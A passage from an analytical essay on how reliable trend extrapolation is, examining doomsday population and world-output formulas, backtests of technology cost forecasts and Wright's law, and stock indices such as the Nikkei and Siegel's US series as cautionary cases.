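Up to 1994, no error in the table is larger than 9%, and most are underestimates. The formula also did better than a rival projection from 1960 shown in the lecture slides, in which population levelled off around 1980. After the mid-1990s the errors grew quickly, and by 2020 the formula gave more than three times the real population.

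A plain exponential would have predicted population far better than the formula over the full period. Growing from 3 billion in 1960 at the formula's rate for that year, about 1.5%, the population would have reached 7.3 billion in 2020, 7% too few. This accuracy is partly luck, because actual growth first rose well above 1.5% and later fell below it. Still, Kurzweil's formula for computing power failed in the same way as the population formula, because both extrapolated past acceleration.

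The population forecast failed because birth rates fell. In 1960, death rates had dropped quickly in much of the world while birth rates were still high, and the gap between the two made the population grow fast. As people became richer and healthier, they had fewer children, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the global birth rate today at roughly half its 1960 level, which is the cut von Foerster and colleagues had called for.

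Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children." This criticism is right about the equation but unfair to the paper, which ends by urging people to have fewer children. The equation assumes that a larger and more capable population always grows faster. For most of history, greater capability did mean that more children survived. Once parents used their greater wealth in other ways, the equation's assumption no longer held, however well the curve had fitted the earlier data.

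### When the break became visible

Later assessments give different dates for the forecast's failure. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, puts population still ahead of schedule in 1994, and the lecture slides show it tracking the curve until about 1999. All of these dates refer to the number of people. By that measure, the formula first overestimated population by more than the original 7% scatter in the late 1990s. In 1999, when the population reached 6 billion, the formula gave 6.6 billion.

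The growth rate diverged from the curve much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula required only 1.7%. From about 1980 the formula required growth faster than that peak, but actual growth never returned to it. Population grew by an average of 1.9% a year between 1976 and 1988, compared with 2.2% on the curve, and by 1.7% a year over the next eleven years, compared with 3.0%. Korotayev probably had the growth rate in mind when he dated the end of the pattern to the early 1970s.

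The population stayed close to the curve for two more decades, partly because growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required, which gave the population a lead over the forecast. The other reason, as Moffett explains, is that poor countries had an unusually large share of young people, so numbers kept climbing after the growth rate had begun to fall. In 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", which is listed in *Papers on World Population*. The title was accurate, but growth had been slowing for almost twenty years by then, and comparing only the population with the forecast would not have shown this.

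Some people saw the change coming. In "The Numbers Game", a chapter of a 1972 book on environmental alarm, John Maddox, then the editor of *Nature*, wrote that there were already signs that social forces would hold back the fastest-growing populations within a few decades.

In 1960, simple arithmetic could have set a latest possible date for the failure. The world then had about 35 births a year for every thousand people. At that birth rate, population could not have grown by more than 3.5% a year even if nobody had died, and the formula requires 3.5% in 1998. Staying on the curve after that would have required a rising birth rate, even with no deaths. The calculation shows that the last quarter-century of the forecast was impossible from the start, though it could not have predicted that growth would peak in 1968.

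### A new fit and a forecast of decline

The physicist Victor Yakovenko repeated the exercise in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (*Physica A*, 2025), using estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted 1/N instead of the population, N. Under hyperbolic growth, 1/N falls by the same amount every year, so the points form a straight line that reaches zero on the date when the population would become infinite. His line reaches zero in 2030, close to the original forecast of 2026.

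However, Yakovenko found that the new data fit hyperbolic growth only from about 1700, and he attributes that growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. Before that, a slower curve fits better. It gives about 190 million people for the time of Christ, whereas the 1960 formula gives 95 million. The two roughly agree by 1700, at about 580 million. So the 1960 formula's close fit over two thousand years depended partly on which estimates of ancient populations were in the reference books of the 1950s.

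The date of 2030 is also less certain than it looks, because a later date can fit about equally well with a different exponent. Yakovenko cites a 2001 study in which Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette fitted data up to 2000 using dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. He chooses 2030 because it best matches his description of what happened next.

That description replaces the infinity with a peak:

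N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where C is 2.63 × 10¹¹. Far from 2030 the 32 hardly matters and the curve is nearly hyperbolic. Close to 2030 it keeps the bottom of the fraction from reaching zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion and then declines. Yakovenko dates the departure from hyperbolic growth to after 2000. But without the 32, his curve gives about 8 billion people in 1998, when there were fewer than 6 billion. Much of the good fit to the late twentieth century therefore comes from the added term, which is further evidence that the break began earlier.

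The forecast of a peak is weak. The formula is symmetrical, so under it, population falls after 2030 as fast as it rose before, to 5.8 billion in 2062. Deaths would have to exceed births by more than 1% of the population a year for three decades. Data from before the peak can't show that the decline will mirror the rise. The physicist Sergei Kapitza had earlier proposed a different way to remove the infinity, in which population levels off and never declines. Yakovenko rejects Kapitza's version because it fits the data badly, but many other curves rise in the same way and then follow a different path.

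Recent growth also counts against a peak in 2030. Yakovenko's formula allows growth of about 0.4% in 2026, and the actual rate is about twice that. He uses the World Bank's count of 8.06 billion for 2023. At the recent increase of about 70 million people a year, the world passed his maximum around the end of 2025. The United Nations, which projects births and deaths separately, expects the peak in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko points out that the UN has been moving its projected peak earlier, and argues that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is fair, but a delay of fifty years would make the curve useless as a forecast.

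### The same curve for world output

The argument for acceleration could still rest on economic output, which kept growing after births fell. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that up to 1973 world output grew roughly with the square of population, and so even faster than population's hyperbolic curve. There were more people, and each produced a larger surplus beyond what they needed to survive.

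In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, fitted a curve of this kind to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His model let the growth rate rise with output and added random shocks with lasting effects, as in a random walk, to allow for events such as the Black Death. Starting from 2019, the median simulated path reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that a path never reached infinity was 1 in 10⁶⁹.

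Roodman did not take this as a forecast. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity avoidable, but concluded that a better description of the past "still predicts an impossible future". In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he calls it reasonable to expect growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is slowing and fewer countries have room to catch up. He used the historical model to challenge that expectation from outside.

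He also backtested the model by fitting it to the data before each date from 1600 onward and comparing its simulated paths with the next actual figure. If the model were right, the actual figures would be spread evenly between the lowest and highest simulated values. But output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above roughly 90% or more of the paths, and all four figures since 1990 were low. Growth in the nineteenth century was faster than earlier history implied, and recent growth has been slower.

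The gap has widened since 2019. Roodman's simpler straight-line version, without shocks, reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. A line through those two values gives about $130 trillion for 2026. Output was $73.6 trillion in 2019, and at 3% a year, roughly its recent pace, it would now be about $90 trillion. The line is already more than 40% too high, and most of its acceleration is still to come.

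Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, explains why growth used to accelerate and how the demographic transition ended that acceleration. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas raised output again. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a forum post about the same research, states that if new ideas get harder to find, even steady exponential growth needs a growing population, and growth can accelerate only if higher output produces more people. Higher output no longer does so. Davidson asks whether AI could restore the link by doing the work of additional people, but that depends on the technology and can't be determined from the historical curve.

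Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, raised a more basic objection in a 2020 essay, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* Scholars partly reconstructed the ancient figures from assumptions about growth, so a curve fitted to them may mostly recover those assumptions. Roodman's first data point, for example, is an estimated 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, the economist Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Roodman is open about this, and quotes the historians Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones on their widely used population figures: "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." He also notes that output growth before 1800 was mostly population growth. The early output figures are therefore largely the population estimates in different units, and they can't independently confirm the pattern.

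The objection matters most for the period before 1700. Yakovenko's figures imply that population grew by an average of about 0.04% a year from 10,000 BCE to the time of Christ and 0.07% a year from then until 1700. This apparent acceleration depends on the estimate of 190 million people at the time of Christ. Other published estimates reach 300 million or more, and with 300 million both averages are about 0.04%. The lecture slides, which use different data, show no steady acceleration either. Their yearly rates are 0.08% from 4000 to 400 BCE, 0.14% from 400 BCE to 1 CE, −0.09% from 1 to 400 CE and 0.10% from 500 to 1700.

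After 1700 the acceleration is too large to be an error of this kind. In the slides, growth is 0.53% a year from 1700 to 1950 and 1.70% from 1950 to 2010. Garfinkel's alternative to a single accelerating curve is a long period of slow growth followed by a break at the Industrial Revolution. Yakovenko needed two separate curves, and the nineteenth-century figures in Roodman's backtest are high. Both results favour Garfinkel's reading. If it is right, the acceleration is confined to about three centuries, and for population it ended in 1968.

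## Testing the trends of dozens of technologies at once

Computers and world population are single cases, and a critic can object that forecasters discuss them because they grew so fast. The best way to answer this objection is to collect many technologies, forecast them all by the same rule and measure the errors. Farmer and Lafond, whose two models of a trend appear in the first section, did this for 53 technologies, including transistors and beer.

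### Thousands of backtests

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and others compiled at the Santa Fe Institute. Each series records the yearly cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity. They removed near-duplicates, which left 66 technologies, then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. Chemicals and metals, such as ethylene and aluminium, make up 39 of the remaining 53.

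The median cost fell by about 7% a year, which halves it in ten years. Only the costs of transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing fell by more than 12% a year. Progress as fast as that of computers was rare, even among technologies that improved.

For each backtest, Farmer and Lafond took the latest six years of costs then available and averaged the five yearly changes. They projected the latest cost forward by that average change each year, as the random walk with drift requires, and compared the forecast with every later year in the series. Repeating this for every possible starting year gave 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for 20 years ahead or less.

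They used so little data for each forecast in order to test as many forecasts as possible. When they used longer stretches, up to 16 yearly changes, the errors shrank. This is some evidence that the trends are steady, because older data would have made the forecasts worse if rates of improvement often changed permanently.

Farmer and Lafond found no significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. In longer forecasts, costs tended to fall more slowly than predicted, though few series are long enough to show this.

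### How fast the errors grow

Farmer and Lafond also derived how large the errors should be. Let the cost be in natural logarithms, so that a change of 0.10 is roughly 10%, and let σ be the size of a typical yearly shock. A forecast τ years ahead has two sources of error. New shocks accumulate, which adds σ² × τ to the expected squared error. The estimated yearly rate of change is also slightly off. If it is the average of m yearly changes, its expected squared error is σ²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in the rate by τ, which adds σ² × τ²/m.

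A forecaster must estimate σ from the same few changes. Allowing for that gives

expected squared error = σ² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where σ is now the estimate. The number m counts yearly changes, so it is one less than the number of years of data. With five changes, the middle factor doubles the squared error. With 33 it adds only 7%, and if σ were known exactly it would disappear.

The observed squared errors were about twice as large as this formula predicts. One likely reason is that shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. Suppose that a fraction θ of each year's new shock carries over into the next year. The last bracket, (τ + τ²/m), then becomes

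[(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63, which nearly doubles the expected squared error for long series. They chose this value because it best matched the observed errors, so the model's agreement with the overall size of those errors does not test it. The fact that a single value fits almost all horizons from 1 to 20 years is better evidence. But when they estimated θ from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25. The larger value probably also compensates for other faults in the model, such as occasional changes in the underlying rate. Farmer and Lafond could not establish that the model was correctly specified.

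They used solar modules as their worked example. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, its price had fallen by about 10% a year, σ was 0.15, and they had 33 yearly changes. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the simple formula gives

0.15² × 32/30 × (17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.62

The square root of the squared error is 0.79, so a typical forecast would be off by a factor of e^0.79, or about 2.2. The correction raises the squared error to 1.14 and the typical factor to 2.9. The central forecast for solar modules in 2030 is $0.15 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about two cents to more than a dollar. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. The uncorrected formula would put it below 2%.

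The table applies the corrected formula to ten-year forecasts for five technologies, using the rates and shocks that Farmer and Lafond list. About a third of forecasts should miss by more than the typical error.

| Technology | Average fall per year | Expected fall in ten years | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2% | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.1 |
| Aluminium | 2% | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 1.5 |
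| Solar modules | 10% | Factor of 2.7 | Factor of 2.1 |
| Memory chips | 36% | Factor of 90 | Factor of 6.5 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | Factor of 4,400 | Factor of 190 |

Across the dataset, technologies that improved faster also had larger shocks, so the fastest-improving ones are the hardest to forecast precisely. Even so, a forecaster in 2013 could be confident that memory chips would get much cheaper within ten years, whereas for aluminium the typical forecast error is larger than the expected progress.

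### Extending the trend in time or in production

A forecast that extends a cost through time assumes that progress arrives with the calendar. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule after studying aeroplane manufacturing. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (everything made so far) doubles:

cost = B × x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is a constant, and each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

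Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with extrapolation in time and four other formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but extrapolation in time was nearly as good. According to the abstract, the square root of the logarithmic error grew by "2.5% per year". In terms of costs, this means a typical forecast was off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

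One formula combined time and production. It fitted the past well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison.

The two leading rules give similar forecasts because production usually grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at a rate g and cost falls at a rate r, then Wright's law holds with exponent w = r/g. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) confirmed this on 51 technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*. For solar modules, cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and each doubling cut the price by 23%. Together, these figures imply that the price fell by about 11% a year, which matches the rate measured directly.

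Lafond's team tested Wright's law using the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would have to guess. Even with this advantage, it predicted only slightly better than Moore's law. This is partly because adding up production over many years smooths out its ups and downs. Cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly steady rate, and forecasting from it is much like forecasting from time.

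The choice of rule will matter if production stops growing exponentially. If growth in cumulative solar production slowed to 10% a year, extrapolation in time would still predict that modules become about 70% cheaper in ten years, while Wright's law would predict only 30%. Nagy and colleagues noted that their database had too few such cases to settle which rule is right. Lafond and colleagues cite one earlier study that found Wright's law far superior, and another in which costs kept falling exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

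The difference also matters for policy. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make solar power cheaper by subsidising more of it. But cheaper products also sell more, so the correlation alone does not show which causes which.

### How technologies got into the database

Databases can be cherry-picked, just as single graphs can. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find in which the product kept the same unit and the source gave both cost and production for at least ten consecutive years. Someone else could apply that rule without having seen the results, but it excludes any product that failed in less than ten years. Researchers also tend to collect such data for products that are getting cheaper, and much of the database comes from the literature on learning curves. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that it probably has a "strong sample bias".

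Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end just before the oil shock of 1973. Manufacturers make most plastics and solvents from oil and gas, so the series would probably look much less regular if they ran for another decade.

Farmer and Lafond selected by outcome when they removed 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, maize and refined sugar. They list the exclusions openly and explain that they were interested in technologies that improve. But they judged improvement on the complete series, and a forecaster in 1960 could not have known which costs would fall. Their backtests therefore can't show how often a technology keeps improving. The finding that 53 of the 66 improved is slightly better evidence, but only for the kinds of technology in the database.

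The removal probably affects the error formula less, because the formula measures how far a cost departs from its own trend and works equally well when that trend is zero. Nagy and colleagues did not require technologies to improve, and refined sugar was among their most predictable. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew in much the same way. The result therefore doesn't depend on a small group of technologies, though repeating the analysis can't correct for technologies that never entered the database.

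Dropping the 13 technologies should also have made the forecasts look better than they were, yet the long-range forecasts were still somewhat too optimistic. The bias would probably be larger if those technologies were included.

Farmer and Lafond mention separate work which found that the prices of oil, coal, gas and more than a hundred minerals all changed by less than a factor of ten over a century. So although exponential improvement is common among the manufactured goods that researchers have tracked, it does not hold for everything people buy.

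### Technologies that stalled or changed speed

The database covers unit costs, so it leaves out some of the best-known cases of stagnation. The official air speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906, when the first was set, to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, when an American reconnaissance jet, the Blackbird, set a new one. That is a doubling every 11 years. At that pace, a jet in 2026 would fly at about 85,000 km/h, twice the speed needed to escape Earth's gravity. The 1976 record still stands, and passengers have flown more slowly since airlines retired Concorde in 2003.

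Someone who extrapolated the speed record in 1976 would have been wrong. Airlines dropped supersonic flight because it cost too much, while aviation kept improving in other ways, such as safety, and fares might have kept falling. But defending the trend by pointing to those other improvements lets a forecaster choose the measure after seeing which one kept improving.

A forecaster using only the latest six years of data, as Farmer and Lafond did, would have noticed the stall within a few years, while one fitting a line to the whole seventy-year record would have taken decades. A shorter window makes estimates respond faster to a change of trend but also makes them noisier, so no choice of window avoids both delay and noise.

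DNA sequencing shows how badly a forecast can fail when the rate of improvement changes abruptly. Sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in late 2007. New machines then cut the cost roughly twentyfold in a year. Someone who extended the 2001–2007 trend to 2013 would have predicted a cost of more than $500,000, a hundred times the actual cost of about $5,000.

Progress then slowed. A forecast made in 2013 by extending the average rate since 2001 would have put the cost of a genome at about $5 by 2022, but the actual cost was a little over $500. The method's first forecast was therefore too high by a factor of a hundred, and its second was too low by about as much. Sequencing costs up to 2013 were so erratic that Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of more than a hundredfold for the second forecast. The miss is consistent with their model, but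 a forecast that uncertain is of little use to anyone planning a laboratory.

### Forecasts compared with later prices

Farmer and Lafond's central forecast for the price of solar modules in 2024 was $0.27 per watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about $0.06 to $1.30. In late 2024 Chinese factories were selling modules for about $0.10 per watt, or roughly $0.075 in 2013 dollars, which is within the range but less than a third of the central forecast. Buyers in other countries often paid more, and many Chinese manufacturers were selling at a loss, so the average price was probably closer to the forecast.

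Their extrapolation of solar deployment did much worse. They noted that if solar energy kept growing at its past rate, it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Farmer and Lafond gave no error range for this extrapolation, and they warned that production is more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. The expert scenario they contrasted with it, in which solar doesn't reach 16% of electricity until 2050, looks too low.

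Experts' tendency to be too cautious about renewable energy is well documented. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Verdolini and three colleagues checked forecasts up to ten years old against actual costs in 2019. Four statistical models, some based on time and others on production, did better than panels of experts. The models' 90% ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC. But both methods produced central forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies.

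The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir gave Quartz one explanation in 2021. He said that experts who predict an 80% fall in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room", even though one had already happened in solar.

These results support extrapolation over expert opinion, but the six technologies were all in the energy sector and benefited from the same government policies, so they are closer to one success than to six. The researchers caution against generalising from so few cases. Nuclear power would have supported the opposite conclusion. Farmer and Lafond report that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

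Later research has continued to find overly pessimistic forecasts for the same technologies. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) states that most energy-economy models had overestimated the cost of renewables and underestimated how fast they would spread. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) states that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries.

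Researchers have also tried to forecast costs for technologies that have no long price record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method from 2024 in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must vary between customers. The method then uses the record of similar technologies to estimate how quickly costs should fall. When its developers tested it on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the developers already knew how the costs of those three technologies had changed.

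*The structure of technological learning* (2026), a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that forecasts with the same learning rate differed substantially depending on whether experience was assumed to carry over between designs and regions. A forecaster who applies Wright's law must make such assumptions, which is a practical argument for the simpler method of extrapolating the trend over time.

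Lithium-ion batteries provide the most recent test. According to EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), the average price rose from $111 per kilowatt-hour in 2025 to $117 in 2026, only the second yearly increase since 2010. After inflation, packs still cost 92% less than in 2010. Prices also vary widely by region. Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026) gives $88 in China and $145 in North America, a gap equal to about three years of price declines at the average rate.

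By these figures, prices fell by about 16% a year from 2010 to 2025. Another such year would have brought the price to about $93, but the actual price was 25% higher. Under the random walk with drift, every later forecast rises by the same 25%, so prices should reach each level about 16 months later. Under a fixed trend line, prices should return to the line. BloombergNEF, the research firm that collects the data, expects prices to fall again in 2027, but they would have to fall by about a third that year to return to the old line.

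## Stock markets as a test of the method

Battery prices missed their trend by 25% in a single bad year. Share prices do that quite often, and critics of trend forecasts use them as a counterexample. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A long-run share index looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale.
2. Few people would trust that line to forecast share prices.
3. So a straight line on a logarithmic graph is not enough, by itself, to justify trust in a forecast of anything else.

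US shares do look like a straight line. The finance professor Jeremy Siegel made their record famous in his 1994 book *Stocks for the Long Run*. *Stocks for the Long Run?* (McCaffrey, 2025) reprints the latest version of his chart. A dollar invested in US shares in 1802, with all dividends reinvested, grew to $2,170,948 after inflation by the end of 2023. The growth rate was 6.8% a year, sustained over more than six orders of magnitude.

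Many people do extend the line when forecasting several decades ahead, though hardly anyone would use it to predict next year's prices. The foreword to McCaffrey's brief calls Siegel's book the "bible" of the financial planning industry and credits it with moving ordinary savers into shares.

The conclusion still holds because it is modest. The stronger conclusion some critics want, that a technology trend deserves no more trust than a share index, would follow only if shares and technologies grew in the same way.

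### Extending the Nikkei from its 1989 peak

The most striking failure of a share-price trend happened in Japan. The Nikkei 225, an average of the share prices of 225 large companies, stood at about 176 when the Tokyo Stock Exchange reopened in May 1949. On 29 December 1989 it closed at a record 38,915.87. It did not beat that record until 22 February 2024, when it closed at 39,098.68 (Reuters, 2024).

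Between May 1949 and December 1989 the index grew by 14.2% a year, doubling every 5.2 years. The table extends the line through the index's values on those two dates. Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks tumble, snapping 6-trading-day winning streak* (2026) gives the latest index level, and Nikkei's *History of Japanese Market* gives the levels for 1950 to 1974 and for 2009.

| Date | Nikkei | Line | Nikkei as a share of the line |
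|---|---|---|---|
| July 1950 | 85 | 205 | 42% |
| February 1953 | 474 | 289 | 164% |
| January 1965 | 1,227 | 1,406 | 87% |
| January 1973 | 5,359 | 4,100 | 131% |
| Autumn 1974 | 3,355 | 5,150 | 65% |
| December 1989 | 38,916 | 38,916 | 100% |
| March 2009 | 7,055 | 499,000 | 1.4% |
| February 2024 | 39,099 | 3.6 million | 1.1% |
| December 2026 | 59,945 | 5.3 million | 1.1% |

In February 2024 the line was too high by a factor of 93. The forecast also depends on the starting date. Starting from the low of July 1950 raises the growth rate to 16.8% and more than doubles the forecast for 2024, to about 7.8 million.

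The usual checks would have given a forecaster in 1989 little warning. The six readings up to 1989 in the table typically differ from the line by a factor of 1.6, even though most of them are famous highs and lows. That scatter gives an R² of about 0.92 by the formula in the first section.

A backtest would also have gone well. Extending the growth rate from May 1949 to the start of 1965 through the end of 1989 would have predicted an index value of 27,000, too low by a factor of 1.4. Ending the measurement at the January 1973 peak instead would have made the forecast too high by a factor of 1.6, and ending it at the autumn 1974 trough would have made it too low by a factor of 2.0. These errors are small for forecasts 15 to 25 years ahead, but all the forecasts cover one country's postwar boom, while the trend still held.

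A forecast made after the crash would have been closer, but still far too high. By August 1992 the Nikkei had fallen to about 14,000, which put its average growth since 1949 at 10.7% a year. Extending that rate to February 2024 gives about 340,000, almost nine times the actual level.

The later record also fits a random walk with drift better than a fixed trend line. From its low in March 2009 to February 2024, the Nikkei grew by 12% a year, not far below its old rate, though measuring from a low makes growth look faster. If the trend were fixed, the index should have moved back towards its old trend line, but it got no closer.

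Even the random walk would have done badly if the forecaster had kept the old growth rate. If the typical yearly shock was 25%, the error formula from the previous section, without its correction for shocks that carry over, gives a typical error of a factor of about 8 over 34 years. An error of a factor of 93 is a little more than twice as large on a logarithmic scale, and errors that large should occur in about one forecast in forty.

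That figure makes the failure look more surprising than it is, because people choose this example knowing that 1989 was a peak. The Nikkei shows that a steady forty-year trend can break completely, but estimating how often that happens requires data from many markets, including the ones that failed.

### Markets that closed

Investors could buy shares in St Petersburg in 1900 and in Shanghai for decades afterwards, until revolutions wiped out both markets. Tracing today's exchanges backwards misses such losses, which creates survivorship bias at the level of whole countries.

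Brown, Goetzmann and Ross (1995) worked out in *Survival* that a surviving market's average return tends to be higher early in its record than late, and that tests on surviving markets tend to reject the random-walk hypothesis even when it is true.

A small example shows both effects. Suppose a market either doubles or halves in each period, with equal chances, so that it has no trend on a logarithmic scale, and closes for good if it falls to a quarter of its starting value. Over four periods there are 16 equally likely sequences, and the market survives in ten of them. Those ten rise by an average of 1.2 doublings, with 0.8 in the first two periods and 0.4 in the last two. Every survivor that fell in the first period rose in the second, because a second fall would have closed it. Someone who studied only the survivors would see an upward trend and a tendency to recover from early losses,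 although the market has neither.

The second effect matters when choosing between the two models, because survivors seem to return to a line after bad years, which makes the fixed trend line look better than it should.

Real markets show a large gap between the winner and the rest. Jorion and Goetzmann (1999), in *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century*, collected share prices for 39 markets going back to the 1920s. Excluding dividends, US prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation from 1921 to 1996, the most of any country, compared with a median of 0.8% for the others. Over 75 years, prices would grow more than 23-fold at the US rate and 1.8-fold at the median rate. A graph of prices growing at 0.8% a year would look nearly flat, so people would be unlikely to choose it as an example of exponential growth.

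Failed markets account for only part of that gap. NBER's *A Century of Global Stock Markets* (1997), a summary of an earlier draft of the same research, compares several worldwide indices. One followed each market only from its last interruption and returned 5.35% a year between 1921 and 1995. Another, which included the failed markets and assumed that each lost half its value, returned 4.74%. Compounded over the period, the difference makes the first index about 55% too high. This is a fairly small error for a worldwide index, probably because the largest markets survived. An investor who had to pick one country in 1921 faced a much wider range of outcomes.

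The Nikkei example doesn't show how often bad outcomes occur. LeCompte's *Stocks for the Long Run Internationally* summarises a 2020 study by Aizhan Anarkulova, Scott Cederburg and Michael O'Doherty, who simulated 30-year investments using records from 39 developed countries between 1841 and 2019. The chance of losing money after inflation was 12.1%, compared with almost zero in simulations based on the US record alone, so a forecaster who knew only the US record would have missed most of the risk.

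The longest records kept to a common standard look better, but they also depend on which markets survived. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton (2026), in *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*, find that US shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, turning one dollar into $3,296. Shares beat bonds and short-term government debt in all 21 countries with continuous records, a group that excludes any country whose market closed for good. For shares outside the United States, Morningstar's *Equities Haven't Always Beaten Bonds. Should I Care?* gives a revised estimate of 4.3%. At that rate, a dollar would have become about $200 over the same 126 years.

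Selection also happens inside an index. Dimson and his co-authors note that railways made up 63% of the US market's value in 1900 and make up less than 1% today, and that about 80% of the 1900 value was in industries that are now small or extinct. The index's trend continues because new companies replace old ones, much as Kurzweil's chart moves from relays to vacuum tubes to chips. McCaffrey cites Hendrik Bessembinder's finding that about 4% of US companies listed since 1926 account for all of the market's gain over short-term government debt. The index's growth is therefore real for someone who owned every company, but it is a poor guide to how a typical company performed.

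### Siegel's line and McQuarrie's revision

Even the successful American market grew less smoothly than its record showed. Edward McQuarrie, a retired professor at Santa Clara University, rebuilt that record stock by stock and bond by bond from old newspapers and company reports. He mainly disputed Siegel's data for the nineteenth century.

Part of the old line was assumed. Siegel's first source for share prices before 1871 had no dividends, so he added a constant 6.4% a year. That was a good guess for the average, since a later compilation gives a midpoint of 6.52%, but using the same figure every year made the line straighter than the evidence justified. The later compilation itself covers only a handful of companies in some months of the 1840s.

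McQuarrie's research lowered the estimate of real stock returns before the Second World War to 5.4% a year, according to Morningstar. If the old figure was 6.8% throughout, a dollar invested in 1802 would have grown to only about a sixth as much by 1941 under the new estimate. The reduction is about an eighth of the height of Siegel's chart.

McQuarrie's essay on his findings, *Stocks for the Long Run?* (2024), gives separate results for each century. A dollar in US shares grew to $322 in the nineteenth century and $837 in the twentieth, after inflation. These are annual rates of 5.9% and 7.0%, so the line for shares stays fairly straight. The line for bonds bends, because a dollar in bonds grew to $594 in the nineteenth century, more than a dollar in shares did, but only to $6 in the twentieth.

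The revision therefore weakens Siegel's comparison of shares with bonds more than his growth trend for shares. For a whole century shares did not reliably beat bonds, which contradicts his claim that they do if you wait long enough. A forecast that extended the nineteenth-century growth of shares to the end of the twentieth century would have been too low by a factor of 2.6, which is a small error over a hundred years.

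McQuarrie also objects to how finance professors draw their charts. He argues that on a logarithmic graph covering a century or more, a few exceptional years look like an advantage that built up steadily. His best example is a chart of American shares from 1926 to 2023, in which small companies returned 11.8% a year and large companies 10.3%. By the end, the small companies had produced nearly four times as much wealth, but their lead disappears without the four best years for small companies.

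He runs the same test on shares and bonds. Without the 12 best years for shares out of 227, shares do worse than bonds. Removing the best years lowers the average of any noisy series, so this result is less damaging than it sounds. Suppose the yearly gap between shares and bonds varied around a fixed advantage for shares in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, roughly the average of McQuarrie's figures for the two centuries. Removing the 12 best years would then cut the measured advantage by about 1.7 points. The full advantage was between three and four points, so ordinary noise explains about half of the effect.

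Siegel's chart also differs from a graph of transistor counts because much of the straightness of its line comes from compounding a fairly stable dividend payout. The investor Robert Arnott, whose analysis McCaffrey reproduces, split US returns from 1800 to 2022 into parts. Reinvested dividends alone multiplied the original sum by 26,500, while growth in real dividends multiplied it by only 10, and a rise in the price investors pay for each dollar of dividends by another 4. On a logarithmic scale, reinvestment accounts for almost three quarters of the real rise. Real share prices rose about fortyfold, or 1.7% a year.

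### How expectations and noise make shares different from chips

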